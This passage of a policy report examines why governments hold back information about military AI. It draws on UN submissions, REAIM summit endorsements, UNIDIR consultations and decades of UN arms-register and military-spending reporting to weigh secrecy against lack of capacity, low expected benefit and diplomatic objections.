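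| France | Several, all in support roles | Describes repeated evaluations and names a defence ethics committee |
| United States | Aegis, Patriot and several guided weapons | Cites published policies, including one on reporting possible violations of the law of war |

The length of a government's reply doesn't show how much it disclosed. In a reply more than four pages long, Russia lists eight ways to control AI weapons, such as limiting the types of target or the time a weapon operates, but doesn't say which of them its own forces use. Israel writes that military use of AI is more common than ever, then recommends legal reviews, careful personnel and oversight by senior officials. Because this advice is addressed to states in general, a reader can't tell how much of it Israel follows.

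China's reply discusses principles and never mentions how its own armed forces use AI. Ten days after the deadline, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published an English version on its website, titled *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), so its diplomats evidently wanted people to read it. The reply was public diplomacy, which made it unlikely to contain military detail.

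The British reply names no system in use either, but it directs readers to documents with more detail. One is a manual from November 2024 that tells defence staff how to put the ministry's ethical principles into practice. Britain therefore wasn't hiding its review procedures, even though it left most of them out of its reply. India lists the five principles of its evaluation framework (reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy) but gives no tests or pass marks, possibly because it was still writing the framework.

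El Salvador and Serbia leave out the same things as China and Russia, but probably for different reasons. El Salvador writes that Latin American and Caribbean countries are behind developed ones in this technology, and Serbia lists a lack of professional staff among the risks. Both may have had little to report, which is much less plausible for China.

France was unusually open. It named Oreille d'or, which sorts through large amounts of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the useful signals, and a translation system that works offline. It also mentioned deepfake detectors and an AI system for training flight crews. South Korea described a pilot project that uses AI at its peacekeeping camp in South Sudan. All of these are support systems. Japan listed target detection among the seven areas where its defence ministry wants to use AI, but named no equipment.

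In its reply, the United States named weapons including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Hellfire and Javelin missiles. Rivals have known about these for decades, so naming them revealed nothing new. The United States cited them to argue that armed forces have long used computers, without legal controversy, for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and that vague new standards could prohibit what many forces already do.

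Governments wrote freely about policy, said less about testing, rarely named systems and never reported failures. The UN hadn't asked about failures or particular systems, so a government that answered only the question it was asked would have left them out even if it had no secrets. The whole pattern is therefore not necessarily evidence of secrecy, although it is roughly what one would expect if governments were worried about rivals.

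France, Britain and the Netherlands belong to the same alliance and face much the same threats, yet only France named systems in use. This also weakens the idea that fear of rivals decided what went into the replies, since the three should then have been more alike. The difference may come from who wrote each reply and what they thought the UN wanted.

Secrecy is a more convincing explanation when a state is at war. Ukraine writes that it has been actively developing and applying AI in the military domain, but it does not describe any applications. It almost certainly had examples to give, and any detail might help the Russian army.

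Two other governments, Pakistan and Indonesia, recommended sharing information about military AI but named none of their own systems. Pakistan proposed that the UN keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities, based on information volunteered by states, and raised the possibility of a UN register of military AI applications. Indonesia recommended that states share their military AI capabilities "where appropriate". They may have wanted to keep their systems secret, had few to name, or seen no point in disclosing first. A state that discloses alone gives its neighbours information without getting any in return, whereas under a register, all states would at least be asked for the same information.

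The Australian Government replied late but, even with the extra time, named no systems or incidents. It described testing only in general terms, saying that all defence technologies go through technical, legal and doctrinal controls. But Australia has held three annual expert workshops on legal reviews of weapons since 2023, and it contributed to a UN website where states exchange information on such reviews. It seems willing to discuss procedures with specialists, so the lack of detail in its reply to the UN is weak evidence of what it would refuse to share.

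### Endorsements at the REAIM summits

The REAIM summits provide a second record of participation, although endorsing a declaration is a much smaller step than writing a reply. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, 58 countries agreed to a joint call to action, according to the Dutch government. Around 60 endorsed the text from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A separate declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, had 58 endorsements by March 2025.

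All 27 members of the European Union endorsed both REAIM texts, making up nearly half of the endorsements each time. Only nine of them wrote their own replies to the UN call. Writing a national position takes more work than endorsing a finished text, which a government can do with one decision by a minister, and EU members often coordinate such decisions.

The third summit's declaration drew fewer endorsements than the earlier ones. Representatives of 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Dawn reported that 35 of those countries endorsed the declaration on the day. China and the United States were among those that did not. Late endorsements raised the total to 45, still well below the earlier totals.

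The clause on sharing information about national oversight is unlikely to explain much of the fall in endorsements, though some of the countries that did not endorse the declaration may have disliked it. The clause applies only "where consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the declaration, share nothing and still claim to have kept its word. The 2024 text had also encouraged states to exchange information, and it received about 60 endorsements.

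The timing is also evidence against secrecy as the explanation. The countries that endorsed the Seoul text but not the Spanish one can't all have acquired new secrets in 17 months. The politics had changed, including relations between the United States and its European allies, and the Spanish text contained more concrete policies. A more specific text could worry a secretive state because it gives other governments something to ask about later. But it could equally worry a state that has no oversight arrangements and doesn't want to admit it.

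The number of endorsements is low, but it is poor evidence of how open or secretive states are, because nobody records what the endorsing states go on to share.

### Meetings, joint statements and civilian requests

Many more states take part when doing so takes less work. In May 2025, a month after the deadline for written views, the UN held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) puts attendance at 96 states, about three times the number that had replied in writing, and notes that every state has a mission in New York. A diplomat already in the city could attend and speak without first getting several ministries to approve a paper.

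The two events aren't fully comparable, and some of the gap could come from their topics. Autonomous weapons are a more familiar subject, with campaigners pressing governments to take a position, and the written call had asked states to concentrate on other uses of AI. But secrecy doesn't easily explain the gap. Autonomous weapons are among the most sensitive uses of military AI, so a state that feared exposure should have been more willing to write about logistics than to discuss weapons in front of other governments.

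Joint statements require even less effort from states. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states saying they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Comparing its signatories with the UN annex shows that 28 of the 42, including Brazil, hadn't sent views on military AI by the April deadline. The 28 also included Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, though no state in sub-Saharan Africa had met that deadline. These governments were willing to take a public position on a sensitive military subject when somebody else had drafted it. That is about equally consistent with a lack of staff and with low expected benefit, because a shared statement takes less effort and carries more weight than a lone submission.

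However, neither the meetings nor the joint statements required states to describe their own forces. By taking part, many states that had not answered the UN call showed that they were willing to discuss military AI in general terms, which is all the call had asked them to do. It is unknown whether they would answer more probing questions.

Requests about civilian AI also help separate secrecy from the other reasons, because a government that ignores a questionnaire about AI in schools and hospitals isn't protecting its army. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and a method for assessing whether a country is ready to apply it. Chile told the UN that it was the first country to use this method. It had adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024, with an action plan of more than 100 measures.

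Chile also answered the UN's request about military AI on time, and a good part of its reply describes this civilian work. Its officials had already written a national policy and completed UNESCO's assessment, so they had plenty of material to reuse. One country can't establish a pattern, but comparing how other states respond to the UN and UNESCO could help test whether secrecy explains missing replies. If the states that missed the UN deadline also tend to leave UNESCO's requests unanswered, military secrecy probably has little to do with it. Secrecy becomes a much stronger explanation if they answer UNESCO promptly and fail to reply only when asked about their armed forces.

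Ghana and Viet Nam were among the countries whose national AI strategies came up in UNIDIR's 2025 consultations, but neither replied to the UN by the deadline. Either government could have sent a page summarising the civilian principles in its strategy and saying that it was still considering how they apply to its armed forces. Such a reply would have revealed nothing about its army and would have been no vaguer than several of the replies in the annex.

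## What officials say about why their governments hold back

Officials explaining why their government stays out of international work on military AI mostly mention unfinished policies, slow approvals and the choice of forum. They seldom mention secrecy. The fullest record of their explanations is Afina's report on the five regional consultations of 2025. The report probably understates the role of secrecy, because the organisers asked why states had not endorsed a declaration, and endorsing one reveals no secrets.

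### What the organisers asked

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised the consultations to prepare for the February 2026 REAIM summit, and UNIDIR led the discussions. Asian and Pacific states met in Seoul in May 2025. European and North American states met in Geneva and online in early June, and states from West Asia and the Middle East met in Islamabad later in June. African states met in Nairobi in August, and Latin American and Caribbean states met in New York and online in December. Afina doesn't say how many states attended and names very few of them.

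Governments described their policies and priorities, then discussed the 2023 and 2024 summits and what they wanted from the next one. The organisers asked about obstacles to endorsing the earlier declarations, but their guiding questions did not cover why a government might ignore a questionnaire or leave its weapons out of a reply.

An earlier round, in the first half of 2024, included a broader question about what helps or hinders cooperation on the responsible use of military AI. Afina reports in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that states across regions considered it critical to exchange information and good practice regularly and formally. Less than a year later, the UN asked every member state for its views, and most missed the deadline. The states that praised exchange may have been sincere, but praising it did not oblige them to share anything, and some may mainly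 have hoped to receive information.

### Unfinished policies and slow approvals

States without a national position on military AI said in the 2025 consultations that not having one was a main reason they had not endorsed a declaration. States that had a position said it made endorsement easier. Other states were waiting for their governments to finish an AI strategy.

Even when a state has a policy, approval can be slow. Several ministries may have to clear a text, each at more than one level. A few states said they first saw the 2024 declaration at the summit. Officials who handle the subject also move to other posts, and their successors may find no record of earlier discussions. Afina writes that this lack of institutional memory is an obstacle to endorsement for many states. Some participants had trouble because the process relied on English.

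These are all capacity problems, and most would delay a reply to a UN questionnaire at least as much. Many states also said with regret that poor coordination between their ministries was a key obstacle to playing a bigger part in international discussions. That remark is more useful here than the others because it concerned participation in general, not just endorsement.

Still, a country with a national AI strategy may not reply to the UN. The AI strategies of Kenya and the Philippines came up in the consultations, but both countries missed the 2025 deadline, as did Ghana and Viet Nam. Even with a general AI strategy, officials may have no agreed military policy to send.

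A government may also lack the facts to share. A ministry that has never seen a supplier's test results can't report them to the UN, even if it wants to. Participants worried that buyers have little insight into systems that belong to foreign suppliers. In one exercise, they imagined buying three AI systems and voted on which of ten assurances mattered most. For an electronic warfare system, 21% of the votes at the African meeting went to information from before deployment, such as the training data and how the supplier had tested the system. No other option got more votes there. The same option got 18% in West Asia and the Middle East, 7% in Europe and North America, and none in Latin America and the Caribbean. Companies and academics could vote too, so these aren't purely official views.

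### Objections to the forum and the text

A significant number of states wanted formal talks between governments to stay inside the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear and every state has a seat. Some of them wanted this partly because they had too few people and too little money to follow several forums properly. Others saw REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards.

States also disagreed about substance. Some Latin American and Caribbean states, which had objected to the passage on nuclear weapons, also wanted more emphasis on preventing risks. Some states didn't think a text on "responsible" AI should encourage the use of lethal force at all. Others argued that, given how wars are now fought, developing military AI was itself the responsible thing to do. A government could hold either view and still be willing to publish its testing procedures.

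Objections to REAIM may well explain why some Latin American and Caribbean governments didn't endorse its declaration, but they don't explain why most of the region didn't reply to the UN. If the forum were the main obstacle, states that disliked REAIM should have been more willing to answer the UN. The region is only a rough test of this, but five of its 33 states (15%) met the UN deadline, almost the same as the 16% for all member states.

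Hardly anyone said outright that taking part brought too little benefit. The closest remarks were complaints about the declarations. Participants worried that each state would apply the declarations as it liked because they are non-binding, and that they set the same expectations for states that can develop advanced AI and states that can't. Some also thought the texts did not adequately address the gap between countries with and without the technology. A government with these complaints might reasonably conclude that it would take on new duties and get little in return.

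Legal bars do not appear among the reasons for not endorsing, which is unsurprising, since an endorsement releases no information.

Most of the stated reasons could hide another one.

| What officials said | Reason it fits best | What else could be behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No national policy yet | Lack of capacity | Low expected benefit, if leaders never made it a priority |
| Slow clearance | Lack of capacity | Strategic secrecy, if defence officials are holding up the text |
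| Staff turnover and lost records | Lack of capacity | Low expected benefit, if nobody thought the records worth keeping |
| Reliance on English | Lack of capacity | Probably little, since outsiders can check it |
| Preference for the UN | Diplomatic objection | Lack of capacity, if staff can follow only one forum |
| A Western-led process | Diplomatic objection | Low expected benefit, if the state expects others to ignore the text |
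| Wording on nuclear weapons | Diplomatic objection | Probably little, since it matches the region's long-standing policy |
| A non-binding text | Low expected benefit | Diplomatic objection, if the state wants a treaty |
| Some topics belong with defence officials | Strategic secrecy | Rivalry between ministries |

Slow clearance is the most ambiguous reason officials give. A diplomat who sends a draft to the defence ministry and hears nothing for three months will honestly report a slow process, but the officer who received the draft may have been busy or may have decided that it should never be shared.

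### Where secrecy does come up

The clearest case is the few states that wanted only defence officials to discuss certain topics. They still favoured talks between militaries, so they were objecting to who would hear the information. This fits strategic secrecy fairly well, but it could also reflect competition between ministries. Many states felt the defence sector had been left out of the discussions in recent years, and a defence ministry that wants a bigger role has good reason to call a subject too sensitive for diplomats.

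Some participants, particularly from West Asia and the Middle East, saw a possible tension between transparency and national security. Afina doesn't say which states raised this. The participants were discussing transparency in a broad sense that included access to information about what a system can do, where it fails and how its developers tested it, and much of this is what a rival would most like to know.

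Secrecy may have been a prominent concern partly because of when the region's states met, in Islamabad on 17 and 18 June 2025. Israel and Iran were at war, and India and Pakistan had fought the month before. Secrecy should matter most to states with a rival nearby. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where participants pointed to the absence of wars between states, the recorded objections were mainly about nuclear weapons, risk and the role of the UN. Europe fits this pattern less well. It also had a major war, yet Afina describes European and North American participants as generally open to letting independent outsiders review military AI systems.

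Votes in the buying exercise show the same difference, though the numbers are small.

| Region | Electronic warfare | Surveillance drone swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 13.3% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.3% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Africa | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 1.5% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Asia-Pacific | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

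*Share of each region's votes that went to independent third-party review, by type of system.*

Participants said outside reviewers could supply expertise they lacked and make the systems more legitimate to the public, but they worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the reviewers, or giving the job to another government body or to parliament. In West Asia and the Middle East, some attributed the low vote to government agencies doing much of the region's research, and they stressed keeping the state in control of its data. They also mentioned foreign interference and systems that operate near sensitive borders.

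The low vote doesn't show that participants opposed outside review, however, because they were choosing priorities. Some preferred measures with a more direct effect on operations. Asia-Pacific participants gave outside review even fewer votes than participants from West Asia and the Middle East did, yet Afina reports no special concern about secrecy among the Asia-Pacific group.

Secrecy came up more directly when the subject was sharing information. After four of the consultations, UNIDIR held a one-day round table for companies, academics and campaigners, which government representatives could also attend. Participants liked the idea of collecting real examples of how armed forces use AI, but they listed three obstacles: people were reluctant to share because of confidentiality and secrecy, they didn't trust each other, and nobody had settled how much information the collection should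 contain. They did not list staff shortages or missing policies.

This suggests that people's answers depend strongly on what they are asked. Those discussing a declaration talked mainly about policy, procedure and wording, while those discussing details of military systems soon mentioned secrecy. But many people at the round tables weren't officials, and companies also use "confidentiality" to mean protecting their designs from competitors, so some of the secrecy mentioned may have been commercial.

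States did share some examples with each other at the consultations, including AI-equipped "smart camps" for troops and peacekeepers, surveillance at sea, and uncrewed systems that protect underwater infrastructure. One government had brought locally developed AI into its air force. Most of the 31 replies to the UN contained less than this, so some governments may speak more freely when nobody will publish their names. But most of the examples involved support, surveillance and protection, and at least one kind was already public, since South Korea had told the UN about AI at its peacekeeping camp in South Sudan. Afina records no government describing a failure of its own system.

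### What states said they would accept in 2024

A UNIDIR workshop in late May 2024 dealt more directly with information sharing. Under the Chatham House rule, delegates from every UN regional group discussed possible confidence-building measures for AI. They scored each measure from 1 to 4 for acceptability (whether it was politically feasible) and again for likely impact. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024) reports the average scores but not the number of respondents.

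| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Share good practice on national AI strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice and lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund training for people who do legal reviews | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Publish how legal reviews of AI weapons are done | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create new international mechanisms on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
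| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

All the measures that involve sharing information scored at least 3, which means moderate acceptability. New institutions were the least popular ideas. Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating existing work and that small delegations would struggle to attend. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

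States were more willing to pay for training in legal reviews than to publish how they conduct their own. Puscas infers that they may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. Fear of revealing secrets to rivals was probably not the main reason, since the proposal called only for general information on methods, with protection for anything sensitive. Publishing lessons from testing also scored half a point higher than publishing review methods, although testing reveals at least as much about a weapon as the steps of a legal review do.

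Politics better explains at least part of the gap. States had argued for years about autonomous weapons at the expert talks in Geneva, and Puscas links the middling scores for legal reviews to polarised views there. A state that wants a treaty may worry that promoting a voluntary measure would weaken its case. A state that does no legal reviews would have nothing to publish, and might be embarrassed to reveal that.

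The differences may also be too small to mean much. A gap of 0.3 amounts to six people choosing a score one step higher if 20 voted, or three if ten voted. Puscas warns that the results only illustrate the views of the states present and that a larger group might have voted differently.

The impact scores provide a little evidence that respondents expect low benefit from sharing. Sharing good practice on strategies and testing scored lower for impact than for acceptability, so respondents had few objections to these measures but expected somewhat less from them. This may help explain how states can support sharing in a survey and then send nothing, since officials can find a measure acceptable without thinking it worth their time.

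The survey found that states were fairly comfortable exchanging methods. It did not ask about naming the systems an army uses or reporting their failures, where secrecy should matter most, so it does not show what states would refuse to exchange.

### What a minister and delegates said at the 2026 summit

Officials seldom discuss these reasons on the record, but Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at the A Coruña summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. According to Dawn, Brekelmans meant that governments want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to restrict themselves when their adversaries may not. "Russia and China are moving very fast," he said, which he thought made it more urgent both to develop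 AI and to use it responsibly.

Brekelmans was talking about limits on weapons, and a state can refuse limits while still sharing information. The United States did not endorse the 2026 declaration, but in its reply to the UN it had named weapons and referred readers to published policies. The Netherlands had helped found the summits, so Brekelmans was describing other governments' hesitation at least as much as his own government's.

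The same dilemma can arise with information that would help a rival, such as failure data, but it is a weak reason to send the UN nothing.

Several delegates and other attendees instead said that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where relations were heading, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This objection has little to do with AI. Afina told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Nobody in Dawn's report attributes the low number of endorsements to the information-sharing clause.

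### How far to trust the stated reasons

The consultations included only governments that were invited and managed to attend, which leaves out some of the states that matter most here. Lack of capacity is underreported as a reason for not sharing information, because a government with nobody to send couldn't say so at the meetings. Secrecy may be underreported too, if governments that consider the whole subject secret stayed away. Participants at the Asia-Pacific meeting noted that the Pacific Islands remained underrepresented.

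Anonymous remarks are also hard to check. Afina writes that "a few", "a number of" or "many" states held a view, so readers can't tell whether the governments that blamed slow clearance were the ones that missed the UN deadline. Anonymity probably made officials more candid, but it also meant they could give misleading excuses without risking their governments' reputations.

Afina was also close to the process. Dawn describes Afina as an adviser on the summit, and South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study. These ties were some reason to give space to complaints about problems organisers can fix, such as late drafts and unclear invitations. But the report also includes criticism that hosts would not welcome, such as the charge of double standards, so the possible bias is a minor worry.

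Officials may not know the real reason. If most were diplomats, they could describe delays in their own ministry much better than decisions in the army. They would also tend to report the first obstacle they met, which hides any later ones. Suppose 100 governments receive a request, and 80 never draft a reply because no office is responsible. The other 20 draft one, but their defence ministries block half of the drafts on grounds of secrecy. In a survey, 80 governments would blame capacity and 10 would blame secrecy. If the 80 then got enough staff to write replies and their defence ministries also blocked half, the number blaming secrecy would rise from 10 to 50. The real rise would probably be smaller, because governments with few staff tend to have less military AI to hide. Even so, a count of stated reasons can't predict what would happen if one obstacle disappeared.

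Governments also have reasons to choose one explanation over another. A government that says a reply would reveal secrets admits that it has them, while one that cites a shortage of staff invites sympathy and perhaps help. Participants at the consultations asked for training, computing power and transfers of technology, so a state might gain by exaggerating its lack of capacity. Others may exaggerate their secrets, as Soviet leaders came to think their own officers had done over inspections. A ministry with no military AI may likewise prefer to say that it can't comment.

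### How to catch a false excuse

Outsiders can most easily detect a false claim of understaffing when they can separate the work needed to answer a question from the harm the answer could do. An understaffed ministry is likely to skip questions that take a long time to answer, while a secretive one is likely to skip questions whose answers would help a rival. Most requests don't separate work from harm, because sensitive questions often also take a lot of work to answer. UNIDIR or another body could separate them by asking four questions.

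| | Harmless | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick to answer** | Which office is responsible for military AI? | Does the army use AI to suggest targets? |
| **Slow to answer** | Can you summarise all your published policies on military AI in English? | What faults did your tests find last year? |

A state that lacked staff would still answer the two quick questions, and "none" would be an acceptable answer to the first. A secretive state would answer the two harmless ones. If a government says it lacks staff but sends a 20-page summary of its policies and leaves the yes-or-no question blank, that explanation is not believable. The test can't separate every reason, because a secrecy law would produce the same blanks as strategic secrecy, and a state that expected no benefit would look much like one without staff.

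A government that knew about the test could also leave the slow, harmless question blank. It would lose only the chance to look open, so the test would catch careless excuses better than determined ones.

Offers of help make it harder for a government to claim falsely that it lacks staff. A government loses nothing by telling a conference that it has nobody to write a reply, but if UNIDIR offers to send a drafter for two weeks, it has to accept or explain why not. If staffing was the only obstacle, the government should accept and then send something, at least on the harmless subjects. A state that turns down free help, or takes it and still leaves out only the sensitive items, probably has another reason. The offer has to match the problem, though, because a drafter can't settle a dispute between two ministries or write a policy that the cabinet has not agreed.

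Outsiders can also compare the reason a government gives with what it does elsewhere. If a government says it has no experts on military AI, but its defence ministry advertises for machine-learning engineers and shows AI-guided drones at arms fairs, then it does have such experts. They may work separately from the diplomats and never have heard of the request, so the comparison only rules out a lack of expertise in the government as a whole.

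According to Afina, many of Africa's AI strategies, and the efforts to write them, date from 2024 and 2025. If these governments held back because they had no policy, more of them should respond the next time the UN asks. If some still send nothing once they have a policy, there must be another reason.

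## What decades of arms reporting show about non-reporting

The UN has asked states to report their military spending since 1981 and their arms transfers since the early 1990s, and many of them don't answer these requests either. These systems are old enough that their rules have changed. When the UN shortened a form or let states reuse a report they had already written, outsiders could count how many more reports came in. Every state gets the same form, and much of the information requested is available from other sources, so outsiders can often work out what a government that didn't report was withholding, and sometimes find that it was withholding nothing.

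### The UN arms register

Through the register, the UN asks each state how many weapons it imported and exported the previous year in seven categories, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. States sent 124 reports in 2001, when the UN had 189 members (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, 2022). By the end of August 2022, only 40 states had reported on their 2021 transfers, and UNIDIR warned in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) that this would be the lowest total in the register's 30 years if no more reports came in.

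Participation has since partly recovered. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) lists 68 reports on 2025 transfers in the register's database and apparently four more on UNODA's website, for a total of 72, or 37% of UN members.

Most of the reports that disappeared were nil returns, in which states declare that they have no transfers to report. Nil returns made up an average of 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 but 10% for 2020, according to Holtom and colleagues. United Nations (2016), the report of an expert group that reviewed the register in 2016, gives enough figures for a rough count.

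| Year | Reports | Nil returns | Reports listing transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 113 | 60 | 53 |
| 2012 | 52 | 13 | 39 |
| 2013 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | 18 | 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | 14 | 40 |

*Nil returns worked out from the percentages in the expert group's report.*

Between 2007 and 2015 the number of reports fell by 59, and about 46 of these were nil returns, which state that a country bought and sold no arms. A state that stops sending nil returns hides only that it had no trade to report, so strategic secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the decline. The totals don't track individual states, so they don't rule out that some started buying arms and wanted to hide it, but it would be surprising if dozens had done so at once.

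A government that expected to buy something sensitive might still stop sending nil returns, so that its neighbours couldn't take a missing report as a sign of a purchase. But failing to report usually doesn't hide an import, because the exporter usually reports the sale. The 2016 group estimated that the register covers around 90% of international arms transfers.

An average of 31 states a year reported exports in 2012–2015, about the same as in the previous four years, while the number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. All 20 of the largest exporters have reported at least once, and half have reported for at least 27 of the register's first 30 years. Only a handful of them published this information 30 years ago. The states with the most to report have therefore been among the most reliable reporters, much as the nuclear-armed states were when the UN asked about military AI.

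The register also invites states to report how many weapons their armed forces already own, which is more sensitive than reporting no imports. In 2013 and 2015, 25 states did so, about as many as in 2008–2011. If states had become more secretive in general, these disclosures should have fallen before the nil returns did. However, the average number of states reporting purchases from their own arms industries fell from 21 to 10 a year, so the evidence from voluntary disclosures is mixed.

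### What governments and experts say about the decline

Few states object to the register itself. No state has ever voted against a General Assembly resolution on it. 163 states voted for such a resolution in 2011, 2013 or both, but 69 of them sent no report from 2011 to 2015. Of these 69, 61 had reported in earlier years, 39 of them between 2005 and 2010.

The 2016 group wrote a questionnaire to find out what was stopping states from reporting. The questions cover whether a state has enough resources to compile its data, faces technical problems, wants help and knows about the website. They also cover whether the register is relevant to the state, whether the state will report by the deadline and, if not, why. None mentions confidentiality or national security, so an official would have to raise the subject unprompted. A questionnaire like this will tend to find capacity problems even where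 secrecy is also a reason for not reporting.

Asking governments why they don't report is also difficult, because most don't reply. The General Assembly had already invited states to say whether the register's lack of a full category for small arms, such as rifles and machine guns, discouraged them from reporting. From 2013 to 2015, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied.

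Another expert group reviewed the register in 2022. According to Holtom and colleagues, the group found that governments lacked staff to collect the data, had a growing number of other reports to write, and didn't see how the register helped with priorities such as terrorism and organised crime. The UN office that runs the register also had little capacity to encourage governments to report. These reasons include both lack of capacity and low expected benefit, and a comparison with the Arms Trade Treaty helps to separate the two.

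The treaty has been in force since 2014 and obliges its members to report their arms imports and exports every year, on a form based on the register's. Some African and Latin American states report under the treaty but not to the register, so they can evidently collect the figures. Holtom and colleagues say that one of the main reasons given for the difference is that the treaty fully covers small arms, whose illegal trade worries many of these states more than tanks do. The treaty is also binding, while the register is voluntary. Both points suggest that these states saw too little benefit in the register to justify filling out a second form.

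Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms sales and military budgets, asked officials about reporting for *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). Three of the region's 11 states replied: Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. Their officials said the time between the UN's request, usually in February, and the 31 May deadline was too short, because several agencies had to release information on their own timetables. Staff moved to other departments, and their successors couldn't always find out what earlier officials had decided. Some reports depended on the efforts of individual staff members.

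The officials also acknowledged that the register puts countries that import their weapons at a disadvantage compared with countries that make them, because it mainly covers transfers. They said this didn't affect whether they reported, which is some evidence against diplomatic objection as a reason for not reporting.

The reports themselves are better evidence about secrecy. Nine South East Asian states have at some point reported actual transfers, and all nine used an optional field to describe the weapons more exactly. Since the reports covering 1995, every report that listed imports has included these descriptions. A government that feared exposure would have sent only the required minimum, which is the number of weapons in each category from each supplier.

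Still, three replies can't represent the region. They include one from Singapore, which has the best reporting record in South East Asia (29 of 31 years), but none from Myanmar, which has never reported.

The officials' explanations also don't account well for the decline. The region's reporting rate fell from 61% in the register's first decade to below 20% in 2012–2021, but governments had short deadlines and staff turnover in the 1990s too. After a review in 1997, the UN even gave them an extra month, moving the deadline from 30 April to 31 May. These problems can explain why reporting was always difficult, but something else must have made governments less willing to overcome them. Fading interest and the growing number of other reports are both plausible causes.

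### Military budgets that were already public

The UN's system for reporting military spending provides the clearest test of whether secrecy explains non-reporting. A government that refuses to send the UN a figure it has already published can't be trying to keep that figure secret. *Promoting Further Openness and Transparency in Military Matters* (UNODA and SIPRI, United Nations, 2010) compares what governments reported to the UN with what they had already published.

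From 2001 to 2009, an average of 74 states a year sent the UN a report on their military spending, while about 120 made at least some spending information public. For 2007, SIPRI found reasonably authoritative figures for 148 of the 165 states in its database. The assessment looked at the 90 states that had given the UN data for at most one year between 2002 and 2008, and recorded what each had put online.

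| What the state published online | States | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 23% |
| A single total | 25 | 28% |
| A basic breakdown | 21 | 23% |
| A fairly or very detailed breakdown | 16 | 18% |
| No regular armed forces | 6 | 7% |
| No established central government (Somalia) | 1 | 1% |

A basic breakdown might separate the army from the navy and air force, or wages from equipment, but it lacks the detail needed to complete even the short version of the UN form. A state in the "detailed" row could generally have completed the short version by copying figures from its own website.

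Secrecy is a very weak explanation for non-reporting by 22 of the 90 states. Sixteen of them had published detailed figures, and the other six had no regular armed forces and could have sent a nil return. The assessment suggests that the 16 may have lacked political commitment and been reluctant to disclose confidential information, but such reluctance is hard to reconcile with what they had already published. South Africa, the clearest case, sent the UN nothing for 2002–2007, yet it published a very detailed defence budget and regularly answered SIPRI's questionnaire, which covers much the same information.

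The 46 states that published nothing or only a total are harder to interpret. The UN form asks for far more than a total, so these states may have been secretive, but a government with poor accounts would also publish very little. Many of these states were African, and case studies in sub-Saharan Africa had found defence ministries that didn't control their budgets, spending that never appeared in a budget, and parliaments that lacked the capacity to check either. The studies also found a culture of secrecy in the armed forces. The United Nations assessment could not separate these causes.

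The assessment concludes that "absolute secrecy" was probably not the main reason states did not report, and that officials more likely gave the report a low priority. This is fair for absolute secrecy, because 62 of the 90 states published at least their total military spending. It is less convincing for partial secrecy, because a state may be willing to publish that total while hiding how much it spends on missiles or research. The assessment accepts that partial secrecy could be the underlying reason in some cases.

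Many developing countries were also more willing to give spending figures to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank than to the UN. A government that wants a loan has a reason to answer the IMF, whereas the UN offers nothing comparable. The UN form also suited these countries badly. Experts designed it in the 1970s to help cut the budgets of the largest military powers, and the UN kept it after giving up on those cuts. It included a column for strategic forces and rows for research and development.

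This comparison suggests that low expected benefit explains non-reporting better than lack of capacity does, at least for countries that had the figures ready. It doesn't rule out a wish to keep the details secret.

### The evidence for secrecy

If states decline to report because they fear their rivals, non-reporting should be most common where rivalries are worst. Some of the record fits this prediction. By mid-2010, India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Syria and North Korea had never sent the UN a report on their military spending. Among the Middle Eastern members of the UN's Asia-Pacific group, only Lebanon and Qatar reported to the UN arms register in 2012–2015.

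Fear of rivals can't explain the global pattern of non-reporting, though it may explain some of it in the Middle East and South Asia. Africa has always had the lowest reporting rate, and the number of reports from the region fell from 17 in 2001 to none in 2015. Latin America and the Caribbean, where wars between states are rare, went from 26 reports in 2002 to six in 2012. Europe has the highest rates even though some of its states are bitter rivals. Russia sent a spending report every year from 2001 to 2010, and Georgia, which fought a war with Russia in 2008, sent one in most of those years. European states have committed to exchanging arms reports through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), so their officials compile the figures anyway.

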